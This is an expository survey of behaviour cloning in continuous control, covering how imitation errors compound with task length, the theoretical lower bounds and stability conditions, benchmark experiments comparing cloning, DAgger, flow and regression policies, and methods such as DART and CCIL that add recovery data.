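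A ball in a bowl is *open-loop* stable because it settles without anyone reacting to its position. A broom balanced on a hand is stable only in *closed loop*, when someone watches it and moves the hand. For a closed loop, u in the formula stands for the input added to the expert's own actions. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) describe incremental stability as the counterpart of recoverability for continuous control.

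If the system is stable with the learned policy in control, errors do not compound. Simchowitz and colleagues show that L is then at most C(2 + L_π)/(1 − ρ), where L_π is the steepest slope of the learned policy. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L_π = 1, this bound is 30 at any horizon. Stability with the expert in control does not guarantee stability with the learner in control. The learner's action is the expert's action plus an error, and if that error grows with the deviation, so does the sum in the formula.

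Here is an invented example. In one direction that the recordings never show, a deviation x halves at each step if nobody acts on it:

x_next = 0.5x + u.

The expert always has x = 0 and takes no action in this direction. As with the toy car, the recordings don't show how to respond to a deviation, and the learned policy happens to output u = 0.7x. It makes no error on the expert's states, but in a rollout x_next = 1.2x. A deviation of 0.001 passes 1 after 38 steps and reaches about 9 after 50. Without any action, it would have shrunk to less than 10^(−18) by then. If more data made the first deviation ten times smaller, the deviation would reach the same sizes only 13 steps later.

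### Two systems that the recordings can't tell apart

A cautious learner could avoid the trouble in this example by doing nothing wherever it lacks data. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem in which that caution conflicts with copying the expert. The core of it is a pair of systems with a visible coordinate v, which varies in the recordings, and a hidden coordinate h, which the expert keeps at zero. With one choice of their parameter, the first system is

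h_next = 1.25h + 0.375v + u_h and v_next = −0.375h + 0.5v + u_v,

and the second is

h_next = −0.9375h + 0.375v + u_h and v_next = 0.5v + u_v.

Both systems are stable when no action is taken. In the first, h by itself would grow by 25 percent per step, but a positive h lowers v, and the lower v then reduces h.

In both systems v affects h, and the expert cancels this effect with u_h = −0.375v. So when an episode starts with h = 0, h stays at zero while v halves at each step. The recordings from the two systems are identical.

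A learner that copies the expert also cancels the leak, which kept h from growing in the first system. Without the leak, the next h depends only on the current h and the learner's response to it. If the learner adds k·h to its action, each step multiplies h by 1.25 + k in the first system and by −0.9375 + k in the second. For h to shrink, k must lie between −2.25 and −0.25 in the first system and between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in the second, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, about −0.16, makes h grow in magnitude by 9.4 percent per step in either system, or roughly 88-fold over 50 steps. The expert, which knows which system it is controlling, removes any h in one step.

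So far nothing has pushed h away from zero, and a learner could copy these linear rules exactly after a few recordings. The full construction therefore starts half of the episodes in another region, where the expert's first action is a complicated curved function of the state. The expert's action brings the system exactly to zero. The learner can only estimate the function, and its error moves h away from zero. The recordings contain no examples of how to respond to that error because the expert never makes it.

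The size of this first error, ε_n, is n^(−s/k) up to a constant, where k is now the number of inputs to the curved function and s is the number of its derivatives that stay bounded. With four inputs and two derivatives, ε_n is 1/√n. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve an on-expert error of order ε_n, but that for at least one of the possible systems its rollout error is at least of order

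the smaller of 1.05^H·ε_n and 1/(M·L²).

Here L bounds the slope of the learned policy and M bounds its curvature. The second quantity covers a policy that keeps h stable by not copying the expert's response to v, because the resulting error is at least that large. With ε_n = 1/√n, adding 100 steps to a task requires about 17,000 times as many recordings to keep 1.05^H·ε_n the same.

### Which learners the bound covers

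The theorem applies to what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies. These respond only to the current state, their average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness they add has the same distribution in every state. Smooth deterministic networks and policies that add Gaussian noise of fixed size both qualify. Fixed noise doesn't slow the error growth, because the difference between two runs with the same noise comes only from their initial deviation and grows as it would without noise.

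The bound applies to any method of learning such a policy without interacting with the system. This includes cloning with any loss and offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data and a known cost to look for a good policy.

The proof depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it knew which of the two systems it faced, it could limit its search to policies that are stable in that system, although Simchowitz and colleagues note that this search might take a lot of computation.

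Several kinds of policy outside the class avoid this particular source of error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system in which x_next is either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, and the learner doesn't know the sign. A smooth deterministic policy behaves like u = kx near zero, so in one of the two cases the deviation grows by at least 20 percent per step. A policy that alternates between u = 1.2x and u = −1.2x brings x to zero within two steps whichever sign is right, and the deviation reaches at most 2.4 times its first value on the way. A policy that remembers its first move can work out the sign from the result. Even a deterministic policy with no memory or clock can succeed if it chooses between the two responses according to the size of x, but it must switch more and more often as x approaches zero, so it isn't smooth.

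Another way to keep the average deviation small is to choose between u = 1.2x and u = −1.2x by tossing a coin at every step. Half of the time x becomes zero and stays there, and otherwise it grows by a factor of 2.4. Starting from 0.001, x needs eight steps of growth to exceed 1, and only one run in 256 gets that far. If any deviation above 1 counts as 1, the average deviation over runs never exceeds about 0.004.

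This example indicates how strong a theorem about policies with state-dependent noise can be. Simchowitz and colleagues prove one for policies whose average action varies smoothly with the state, given enough recordings. The error again grows like 1.05^H·ε_n, but only until it reaches ε_n raised to a power somewhat below 1. On long tasks, rollout error therefore falls more slowly than on-expert error as data accumulates, but it stops growing with H at a level that shrinks with more data. The theorem uses a cost measure that gives extra weight to rare large errors. The team suspects that the same result holds for average cost but has not proved it.

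They also simulated a four-dimensional version of the hard system, with 8,192 recordings and rollouts of up to 32 steps. As training went on, the error on held-out expert states fell while the rollout error rose. A plain network trained on squared error did badly. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step, did better. Diffusion policies that carried out four or eight predicted actions before observing again did better still, and their errors did not grow exponentially. Even random control inputs, whose deviations don't accumulate in this system, did better than every learned policy. They designed this system to defeat simple policies, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues have since proved a general guarantee for executing several actions between observations in open-loop stable systems.

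### Systems that are unstable without control

None of these escapes works in general if the system is stable only while the expert controls it. For such systems Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

the smaller of 2^H·ε_n and 1,

and it holds for every way of learning from the recordings, including policies that are random, jump abruptly or remember the whole episode. A first error of 0.001 can grow to order 1 in ten steps.

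The proof requires the state to have at least 43 dimensions for a task of 100 steps and 61 for 1,000 steps. In one dimension, the alternating policy would still work because there are only two possibilities to account for. With many dimensions, there are too many possible responses to try before the deviation becomes large.

*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) gives an older and much simpler example of exponential error growth in an unstable system. The system doubles two of its coordinates at each step unless the controller cancels them. On average, only one episode in n starts with the second coordinate away from zero, where n is the number of recorded episodes. With probability of at least 18 percent, none of the recorded episodes starts this way, and cloning can then fit the data perfectly with a policy that ignores the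 second coordinate. The error doubles at every step when that policy starts from the rare state.

In that example, the failure affects only one episode in n. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the average loss per episode is at most H/n, which is small when there are many recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore needed errors to grow in a fixed share of episodes, and they prove that this happens for both stable and unstable systems.

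### Conditions under which cloned policies stay close

Most positive results for continuous actions require the learned policy to behave well slightly off the expert's path. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states this requirement for a tube around that path. In the exponential setting, if the learned action is within (1 − ρ)ε/C of the expert's at every state within ε of the expert's trajectory, the whole rollout stays within ε of that trajectory.

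The proof is by induction on the time step. If the rollout has stayed inside the tube so far, every action has differed from the expert's by at most (1 − ρ)ε/C. Incremental stability then limits the next deviation to C(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) times this bound, which is at most ε because the sum is at most 1/(1 − ρ). The next state is therefore also inside the tube. The condition on the actions doesn't depend on the horizon. For C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a tube of radius 0.1 requires actions accurate to 0.01 throughout. In the example with 20 percent growth, ρ is 0.5, so the condition allows an error of at most 0.5ε at the edge of the tube, but the policy errs by 0.7ε there.

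Pfrommer and colleagues meet this condition by training the policy to match the expert's derivatives as well as its actions. The derivatives show how the expert would respond to small deviations, even though the recordings contain no such deviations. In the example, any slope below 0.5 instead of 0.7 would have kept the system stable.

The number of derivatives the learner has to match depends on how strongly small disturbances affect the expert's system. If a small disturbance of size x moves the state by much less than x, plain cloning is enough. If the effect is proportional to x, as under the exponential stability formula, the learner also has to match the first derivative. If the effect is of order x^(1/r) for r > 1, the learner has to match about r derivatives, and the number of recordings required for an accuracy of ε grows like ε^(−r).

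In a ten-dimensional test system with adjustable stability, errors began to rise at roughly the points the theory predicts. Pfrommer and colleagues then tested the method on four simulated robots, including a walker and a humanoid, in episodes of 300 steps. On the hard tasks, cloning that also matched the first derivative needed far fewer recordings than plain cloning. It came close to or outperformed both DAgger and DART, which disturbs the expert while recording.

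The method needs a differentiable expert, or at least one it can query at slightly shifted states, such as a neural network or a planning program. Recordings of human driving are not enough, so the lower bounds for learning from recordings alone don't apply to the method. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) extends it to distributional robustness and safety.

Tu and colleagues obtained an earlier guarantee by restricting the learner to policies that keep the system stable. If any two trajectories under the expert converge exponentially, the number of recordings needed for an imitation error of ε is of order q/ε², where q is the number of adjustable parameters, and doesn't depend on the horizon H. If trajectories converge more slowly, the bound does depend on the horizon. It grows with H³/ε⁴ in one family of systems whose small deviations die out at a polynomial rate.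 However, checking whether a policy keeps the system stable requires knowledge of the dynamics, which the learner in Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound doesn't have.

Tu and colleagues tested a softer version of the restriction, a penalty during training, with 250 recordings of 100 steps. In the most stable of five systems, the penalty reduced the typical final distance between the cloned policy and the expert from 0.34 to 0.15. In the least stable system, it reduced the distance only from 2.07 to 1.90.

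A third approach puts the stability into the actions themselves. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, have the learner predict short sequences of simple feedback controllers, each of which steers the system back toward a recorded trajectory. Their guarantee also covers experts who sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The chance that the rollout strays from the expert's trajectory by more than ε at any step is at most of order

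Hε + (1/ε²) × the sum over steps of the error in the predicted action distribution.

The constants depend polynomially on how stable the controllers are, so nothing in the bound grows exponentially. Block and colleagues also add noise to the states, both during training and when the policy runs. On a simulated drone, a policy trained this way on one demonstration outperformed a policy trained on ten demonstrations without controllers or noise, though the first policy's results varied widely. The method requires controllers, which can come from a robot's built-in position control or be computed with a simulator.

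Simchowitz and colleagues add a result for plain cloning, which needs neither derivatives nor controllers. It requires expert recordings that are sufficiently *spread*, meaning that the states at each step after the first have a probability density that varies gradually over a convex region containing nearly all of the probability. The expert has to keep the system stable, but the system may be unstable without control. If the learned policy and the expert's are both smooth, a close match over such a region also forces their slopes to match, which provides the tube. Rollout error is then at most of order

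H·d·C²/(1 − ρ)² × (on-expert error + √η),

where d is the number of state dimensions and η is the probability outside the region or near its edge.

The bound now grows linearly with H, but it can still multiply the on-expert error by a large factor. For H = 50, d = 4, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, that factor is 20,000 before any further constants. Since the total cost over 50 steps can't exceed 50, the bound is informative only when the on-expert error is below 0.0025. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-system construction, because the recordings there have no spread in the hidden direction. When the expert is deterministic, spread in the recordings has to come from varied starting states or from disturbances added while recording.

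### Sorting actions into bins

Robot policies that share their architecture with language models usually predict discrete symbols, so engineers divide the range of each action into bins and train the network to predict the right one. Log loss is then useful again, because the network can pick exactly the right bin. But the robot carries out a representative value for the bin, such as its midpoint. With bins 0.02 wide, the midpoint can be off by 0.01 at each step even when the network picks the right bin, and more recordings don't reduce this error.

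Cao and Xie prove that this error need not compound exponentially. Their regret bound has two terms. The first comes from the limited number of recordings and matches the best possible rate. The second comes from the size of the bins and grows only polynomially with the horizon. They also prove lower bounds that generally match this regret bound.

The theorem requires the system to be incrementally stable under the expert. It also requires the expert's binned policy to be smooth in a strict sense, choosing each bin with nearly the same probability in any two nearby states. A deterministic driver violates this second condition wherever the steering angle crosses the edge of a bin, because the probability of the old bin drops from 1 to 0. Cao and Xie also define a looser version of this condition that ignores differences between actions below some threshold. They show that the usual requirement,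 that a small change in state produces a small change in action, is not enough to prevent exponential growth.

The choice of bins also matters. If the bins have a fixed width, every possible action is close to the one that represents its bin. Some systems instead learn a set of representative actions from the data. These can approximate the expert's actions well on average but still violate the smoothness condition, which can lead to large regret. Cao and Xie propose a remedy that uses a model of the environment and doesn't need the binned policy to be smooth.

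### How special the hard systems are

The systems in the stable-case lower bound are smooth and deterministic, they settle by themselves, and a controller can correct any deviation in one step. They are unusual in that the correct response to a hidden deviation in one system is destructive in the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system is the real one. Engineers usually know more than that about a robot. For example, they know that turning a steering wheel left moves the car left, and a policy that used this fact would not have to hedge between opposite responses.

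The recordings are also unusual in having no movement in the hidden direction. Human drivers wander within their lane, so their recordings include some corrections. A planning program that follows nearly the same path every time produces recordings closer to those in the construction, particularly for a robot with many joints.

Physical robots often have built-in controllers that adjust an arm many times a second to move it to a commanded position. Zhang and colleagues point out that the combination of arm and controller is typically stable in open loop when the policy's actions are position commands. The bound for unstable systems then doesn't apply. The bound for stable systems can still apply if the learned policy is simple, but many current robot policies are not, because they use diffusion or execute several actions at a time. The bound for unstable systems can apply to a policy that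 balances a robot by setting motor forces directly.

Feedback between a learned policy and its environment also magnifies small errors in standard benchmarks. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, cloned a simulated two-legged walker from 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each. The expert and the dynamics were deterministic, and the learner's policy class contained the expert. The on-expert loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward in rollouts swung widely, even between consecutive updates of the network's weights. The swings continued when the team supplied fresh recordings at every training step, so a shortage of data didn't cause them. Using a running average of the weights removed most of the swings. Averaging would not help in the two-system problem, where the recordings lack information the learner needs.

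Tu and colleagues also found little need for explicit stability constraints in a linear system where they could check stability exactly. The constraint made a small difference only when the expert was close to unstable and there were few recordings. They took this to mean that good policies tend to be stabilizing anyway, and dropped the constraint from their main implementation.

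## Simulation experiments on task length, training loss and task success

Researchers can run a cloned policy hundreds of times in a simulator and compare its reward with the task length, the number of recordings or its training loss. These comparisons test two concerns from the proofs, that errors grow faster than task length and that a low loss on expert states is a poor guide to what happens in a rollout.

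### Early tests on games and handwriting

In 2011 Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with plain cloning on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. More recordings did not help the cloned policy in either game. In the kart game, the expert was a person with a joystick, and the learner set the steering five times a second as a linear function of an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

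In the Mario test, each round added 5,000 examples, and the score was the distance Mario covered in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The best version of DAgger averaged 3,030 units.

A third test was to read 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that looked at each letter alone got 82 percent of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, which was always correct during training, raised this to 83.6 percent. DAgger, which trains on the classifier's own earlier predictions, reached 85.5 percent. The gain was small, and only a small part of the input depends on earlier predictions.

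Ross and colleagues compared the methods at equal amounts of training data, so DAgger's better results did not come from having more examples. Their linear policies had little chance of matching the experts. The Mario expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner worked from features of the last few images. These tests therefore probably belong to what Spencer and colleagues call the hard regime. Ross and colleagues also kept the lap and the time limit fixed, so they did not test whether the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

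### Benchmarks that plain cloning solves

Ten years later, Spencer and colleagues retested plain cloning on the benchmarks that imitation-learning papers had used to show the advantages of newer methods. With no restriction on the policy class, it gave excellent results, which contradicted the earlier literature and put the benchmarks in the easy regime. For such tasks, they recommend collecting as much data as possible and using a sufficiently broad policy class.

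This result weakens earlier claims that cloning fails on those benchmarks, but it doesn't show that cloning works on harder problems. Spencer and colleagues note that practitioners kept reporting compounding errors in self-driving cars, and they call for new benchmarks that reproduce the problem.

Spencer and colleagues also dispute a 2019 explanation by de Haan and colleagues, who found that a policy can do worse when it receives more information, such as its own previous action. De Haan and colleagues attributed this to the learner mistaking the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues found no hidden causes in those experiments, because the learner could observe every relevant variable. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited policy class, which leads the learner to repeat its last action, like the braking car described earlier.

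### Changing the length of the task

Foster and colleagues varied the horizon H in four tasks, each with a neural network as the expert. They recorded n expert episodes of H steps, then trained a second network with log loss, starting from random weights. The second network had the same architecture as the expert, which guarantees that the policy class contains the expert's policy. They also rescaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 on average at every horizon.

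| Task | Input and actions | Expert | Regret as H grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, a simulated walking figure | 17 numbers describing the state; 6 continuous actions | Small network trained by reinforcement learning | Flat |
| BeamRider, an Atari shooting game | Colour image; 9 actions | Convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning | Flat or slightly falling |
| Car, a grid with lanes and obstacles | Image of the lanes ahead; 3 actions | Network trained on 20,000 episodes of optimal driving | Slightly rising |
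| Dyck, closing brackets in the right order | The brackets so far; the next bracket | Small language model | Rising |

In Walker2d and BeamRider, H ranged from 50 to 500. Because of the rescaling, "flat" means that the policy loses the same fraction of the expert's reward at every length, so the unscaled loss grows in proportion to H. If regret grew with the square of H, a policy that lost 2 percent of the reward at H = 50 would lose about 20 percent at H = 500. Foster and colleagues saw no such increase.

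A longer task also supplies more examples when the number of recordings stays fixed. With 100 recordings, the learner gets 5,000 state-action pairs at H = 50 and 50,000 at H = 500. The team suspects this is why regret fell in BeamRider. The design matches the theorem, which counts episodes, but it doesn't test whether a few long recordings are as useful as many short ones, which matters to anyone with a fixed number of hours for demonstrations.

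Foster and colleagues attribute the rising regret in the bracket and car tasks to the more complex policies that longer tasks can need. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices and took the logarithm. This measure rose steeply with H in the bracket task and only a little in the car task, in line with the growth in regret. In Walker2d and BeamRider they used the same expert at every length, so its complexity could not change. The explanation fits the theorem's log|Π| term, but the evidence for it is a proxy measured in only two tasks.

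Log loss had little practical advantage over squared error in the experiments. The two worked about equally well in Walker2d and the car task. The Walker2d policy outputs a normal distribution over actions, and for such policies the two losses are nearly the same. In BeamRider, the squared-error policy failed to learn even from 500 recordings, which the team attributes to numerical instability or poor settings.

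These tests were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and they confirm its prediction in two tasks. They do not cover human experts, who are inconsistent and may react to things the learner can't see. The team also made the Walker2d and BeamRider experts deterministic for the recordings.

### Choosing a policy without running it

Training produces a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at different stages, and engineers have to pick one. If they can't test each one on the task, the obvious choice is the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out recordings.

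Foster and colleagues tested whether held-out loss predicts reward on Walker2d, with H = 500 and 500 expert trajectories. Under log loss, held-out loss tracked reward closely over a training run. The link was weaker under squared error, where some policies with about the same loss earned very different rewards. The Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories predicted reward well in both cases, but estimating it requires rollouts.

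Part of this correlation may come from comparing early checkpoints with late ones, since both loss and reward improve as an untrained network learns. Choosing among good checkpoints is harder, as the reward swings in Block and colleagues' simulated walker show.

The evidence against held-out loss is stronger in robot manipulation. Many of the tests in this area use Robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues published in 2021. It contains five simulated tasks with recordings of people operating the robot arms remotely. Some sets of recordings come only from skilled operators, and others come from a mixture of skilled and unskilled ones.

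*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) reports, for most policies, both the success rate of the best checkpoint and the average over the last five. The two often differ by ten percentage points or more. In an extreme case, an image-based policy for the Robomimic task Square succeeded 90 percent of the time at its best checkpoint but averaged 4 percent over its last five. Published best-checkpoint scores come from running many checkpoints and choosing one, which is much easier in a simulator than on a real robot.

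The team then compared held-out loss with success on Tool-Hang, a Robomimic task that requires a very precise insertion. They tested two kinds of policy. A *regression* policy computes one action in a single pass through the network and trains on squared error. A *flow* policy, like the diffusion policies described earlier, starts from random numbers and turns them into an action over several passes. Each cell gives the success rate, with the held-out squared error in parentheses:

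| Network | Regression | Flow, 1 pass | Flow, 3 passes | Flow, 9 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 54% (0.063) | 36% (0.053) | 44% (0.052) | 58% (0.053) |
| Transformer | 18% (0.084) | 6% (0.093) | 72% (0.092) | 68% (0.089) |
| Diffusion transformer | 20% (0.063) | 62% (0.082) | 76% (0.080) | 76% (0.080) |

For the transformer, going from one pass to three raised the success rate from 6 to 72 percent and left the loss almost unchanged. In the last row, the regression policy has the lowest held-out loss but by far the lowest success rate, so selecting a policy by loss would have led to the worst choice.

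These numbers come from one task, and the policies had full state information instead of images. Tool-Hang has the largest gap between the two kinds of policy, so the mismatch may be smaller on other tasks.

### Why generative policies do better on some tasks

Flow and diffusion policies are *generative*, meaning that they learn a distribution over actions and sample from it. Many researchers believed that they outperform regression because human demonstrations contain several good actions for the same situation. If some drivers pass a parked van on the left and others on the right, a regression policy may learn the average and drive into the van, whereas a generative policy can choose a side.

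Pan and colleagues compared regression and flow policies on 28 benchmarks with inputs that included full states, images, three-dimensional point clouds and language instructions. Earlier comparisons had often given generative policies newer, more powerful networks, so they used the same networks for both, with about 20 million parameters in the main single-task tests. Flow policies were then more than 5 percent better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. Regression sometimes did better. On the image-based Transport task, using recordings from skilled operators, a transformer trained by regression succeeded 94 percent of the time at its best checkpoint, compared with 80 percent for flow.

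Flow policies do have an advantage on Tool-Hang, but several findings count against the explanation that it comes from choosing between distinct options. Averaging such a policy's choices should ruin its performance, yet averaging 64 sampled actions at each decision lowered success only from 80 to 76 percent. Actions sampled in ambiguous situations, such as when the robot could push a block round either side, also formed single clusters instead of separate options.

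Pan and colleagues also removed the variation from the demonstrations by recording a trained flow policy with its randomness switched off. Trained on these recordings, flow succeeded 72 percent of the time and regression 64 percent, compared with 78 and 58 percent on the human recordings, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. They conclude that variation in the demonstrations does not explain the whole difference, but the smaller gap suggests it may explain a good part. The comparison isn't clean, because the new recordings include only successful episodes and reflect the flow policy's own behavior.

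To isolate the cause, the team built a simple policy with two passes. The first pass predicts the expert's action from the observation. During training, the second pass receives the expert's action with random noise added and predicts the clean action. When the policy runs, the second pass receives the first pass's prediction instead. Although this policy does not learn a distribution and always gives the same output for the same input, it succeeded on Tool-Hang 80 percent of the time. Success was 54 percent without the noise, and also 54 percent for a single pass trained with noise. It was 42 percent for a two-pass version whose first prediction received no training signal of its own.

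The noise seems to matter because of a problem similar to covariate shift within a single decision. Without noise, the second pass of a two-pass policy receives only perfect guesses in training but imperfect ones when the policy runs. Training on noisy guesses prepares the second pass for those errors.

The team has less evidence on why the second pass helps the robot. They propose that it keeps actions close to what an expert would do, even in states the expert did not visit. To test this, they nudged the system off the expert's path and measured how far each policy's action was from combinations of the expert's actions in similar states. Flow and the two-pass policy stayed closer to these combinations than the other policies did. The test covered only 32 states of one task, and the team has no theory of why these two policies stayed closer.

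They also measured how sharply a policy's action changes in response to a small disturbance in the state. The average was 1.71 for regression and 1.41 for flow on Tool-Hang, and 0.90 and 0.45 on the block-pushing task Push-T. In the continuous-control theory described earlier, a sharper response makes deviations more likely to grow. Lower sensitivity alone doesn't guarantee success, though, and the two kinds of policy differed little in success on Push-T.

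The main finding concerns benchmarks, some of which are still too easy to separate methods. On Lift, the simplest Robomimic task, every method's best checkpoint scored 100 percent. The tests cover flow policies but not other generative designs such as diffusion. The team also did not vary task length, so the results concern how precisely a policy acts, not how its errors scale with the horizon.

### Changing only the optimizer

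Two networks with the same data, architecture and loss can still behave differently in a rollout if they were trained with different *optimizers*, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. In *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed only the optimizer.

Some of the input features to a network layer vary much more across the recordings than others. When a linear layer is trained with squared error, the correction to a mistake in its response to a feature is proportional to that feature's variance. If the standard deviation of the car's sideways offset is a tenth that of its speed, mistakes in the response to offset receive a hundredth of the correction. These mistakes barely raise the average loss, but the offset grows once the network takes over the steering.

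The method compensates by multiplying each layer's gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. This evens out the features before a standard optimizer, such as Adam or Muon, makes the update. Zhang and colleagues found that it increases training time by roughly a quarter.

They first cloned experts on two simulated bodies, a humanoid and a running two-legged cheetah, from 10 to 50 recordings. They combined the method with four standard optimizers and tuned every version separately. All versions used a running average of the weights, the remedy Block and colleagues had found for reward swings. Policies trained with the modified optimizers earned higher rewards, but their training and held-out losses were not consistently lower. On the image-based Tool-Hang and Transport tasks, the modified versions again did better, succeeding more often with equal or higher training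 loss. Each robot result is based on three training runs, and the manipulation scores are for the best checkpoint.

The team also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to math problems. They tried seven learning rates, which set the size of each update, and tested the final models on GSM8K and other math problems. With AdamW, a standard optimizer, higher learning rates gave a lower held-out loss but worse answers. With the modified version, a lower loss generally went with better answers.

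On GSM8K problems where the model writes out its reasoning, the new method raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across seven learning rates. At the two highest rates, where AdamW collapsed, accuracy rose from 51.6 to 81.9 percent and from 14.5 to 78.4 percent. Those two gains alone would raise the average by about 13.5 points, so at the other five rates the new method must have been nearly 4 points worse than AdamW on average. The method therefore mainly makes training more tolerant of a high learning rate, though its best model also beat AdamW's best.

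The AdamW result limits the conclusions that the Walker2d test can support, because the language model was trained with log loss, which tracked reward closely in that test. One possible reason for the mismatch between loss and success is that fine-tuning froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, so the policy class may not have contained the policy that produced the solutions. In the earlier example of fog and diversions, the policy class did not contain the expert's policy, and log loss was lower for a candidate that failed in more episodes. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the mismatch to uneven learning of features, which they demonstrate in a small linear model. Their experiments with robots and language models compare losses with outcomes but do not separate these two explanations.

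## Training on noisy or synthetic recovery data

If a driver always stays in the middle of the lane, the training data has no examples of how to return to it. DAgger adds such examples, but only by letting a partially trained policy drive. Engineers can also add recovery examples to the training data beforehand, either by computing them or by disturbing the expert so that it has to recover.

### Shifted road images

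In 1990, Pomerleau used software to make 14 extra copies of each image from a van's camera, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be off centre or pointing the wrong way. He knew the camera's position relative to the ground, so he could compute the copies accurately using perspective geometry.

Each copy also needed a new steering label. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and calculated the turn that would take the displaced van to that point. For example, the point might be seven metres ahead, the distance Pomerleau had used for the artificial roads of 1989. If the driver is going straight, the label for a copy that shows the van one metre to the right is then a left turn with a radius of 25 metres.

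In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) describes a version with shifts only, seven to each side in steps of 0.25 metres. The network trained on a buffer of 200 images, and each new image and its copies replaced 15 old ones, to keep the network from forgetting how to take curves during a long straight stretch. After training while a person drove the van at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer it at up to 20 miles per hour, including on a two-lane highway. Neither paper reports a run without the altered images, so their results don't show how much those images contributed.

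This method depends on a formula for the right correction. Lane keeping has one, but no similarly simple rule gives the torques that would rebalance a walking robot.

### Noise in the shape of the learner's errors

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gets the corrections from the expert. During a demonstration, a computer adds random noise to each action before the robot carries it out, but records the action the expert intended. In a car, the steering system would randomly turn the wheels a little too far left or right. The car would wander, the driver would steer back, and the recordings would contain off-centre states with a sensible response to each.

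The noise should push the expert into the states that the learner's own mistakes will lead to. DART therefore trains a first policy on a few recordings and measures its errors on held-out ones. If e is the difference between the learner's action and the expert's, written as a column of numbers with one entry per control, the noise has covariance

Σ = average of e·eᵀ.

If the network makes large errors in steering and small ones in throttle, the noise is also larger in steering than in throttle. If the network tends to brake when it steers too far left, the noise combines those two errors as well. The network's errors on expert states are smaller than the errors it will make once it drifts, so DART also multiplies the noise covariance Σ by a guessed factor. It then collects more demonstrations with this noise and retrains the network, and can repeat the cycle.

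Laskey and colleagues prove that, when the loss is at most 1 per step, the loss on the noisy recordings and the loss in rollouts differ by at most H·√(KL/2). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the learner's trajectories differ from the recorded ones. It is infinite for an undisturbed deterministic expert, because the learner takes actions that the expert never would. Laskey and colleagues show that Gaussian noise makes it finite. The guarantee is weak, because the two losses can never differ by more than H, and the bound is below H only when the divergence over the whole trajectory is below 2.

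The experiments are more persuasive. The first ones used four walking or running bodies simulated in MuJoCo, with a trained network as the expert. DART performed as well as DAgger on all four, while plain cloning did worse on the two-legged walker and the humanoid. On the humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5 percent, whereas the policies DAgger ran received over 80 percent less reward than the expert. DART also needed about a third of DAgger's computing time because it retrained less often. Untuned noise with a variance of 1 on every control produced unsafe policies.

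In DART's real-robot experiment, four people taught a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each method, so every policy trained on 40. Plain cloning succeeded 49 percent of the time. DART succeeded 79 percent of the time with noise at three times the measured variance, and 72 percent at six times. The team suggests that the stronger noise may have been too much for the teachers, but with only four of them, the seven-point gap could also be chance.

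### Corrections from a learned model

*CCIL* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generates corrections from the expert's recordings alone, without disturbing the expert. It trains a dynamics model on the recordings to predict how an action changes a state, then runs the model backward to find states near the recorded path from which a given action leads onto it.

*BackTrack* and *DisturbedAction* are two ways to generate corrective training examples. *BackTrack* keeps a recorded action and looks for a different state from which that action would lead to the expert's state. *DisturbedAction* changes the action slightly and looks for the state from which the changed action would lead to the expert's next state. Suppose a driver in the centre of the lane steers straight. If *DisturbedAction* changes the steering so that the car moves five centimetres to the right, the matching starting state is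 five centimetres left of centre, and the training set gains a correction that no driver made.

The model must be right about states it has never seen, so Ke and colleagues penalise it in training for changing too steeply around the recorded data. They prove that its error at a BackTrack state is at most

training error + (K₁ + K₂) × distance from the expert's state,

where K₁ and K₂ limit how quickly the real and the learned dynamics change with the state. If both are 0.1 and the new state is 5 centimetres away, the second term is 1 centimetre. If both are 1, it is 10 centimetres, twice the offset that the label should correct. The method therefore throws out labels too far from the recordings.

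Labels can be inaccurate even over short distances. On a simulated pendulum, whose true dynamics can be calculated, the labels missed the expert's state by 0.024 on average. The theoretical limit on this error was 0.065, but it assumed a displacement of only 0.005. If that displacement is typical, the average error was about five times the displacement.

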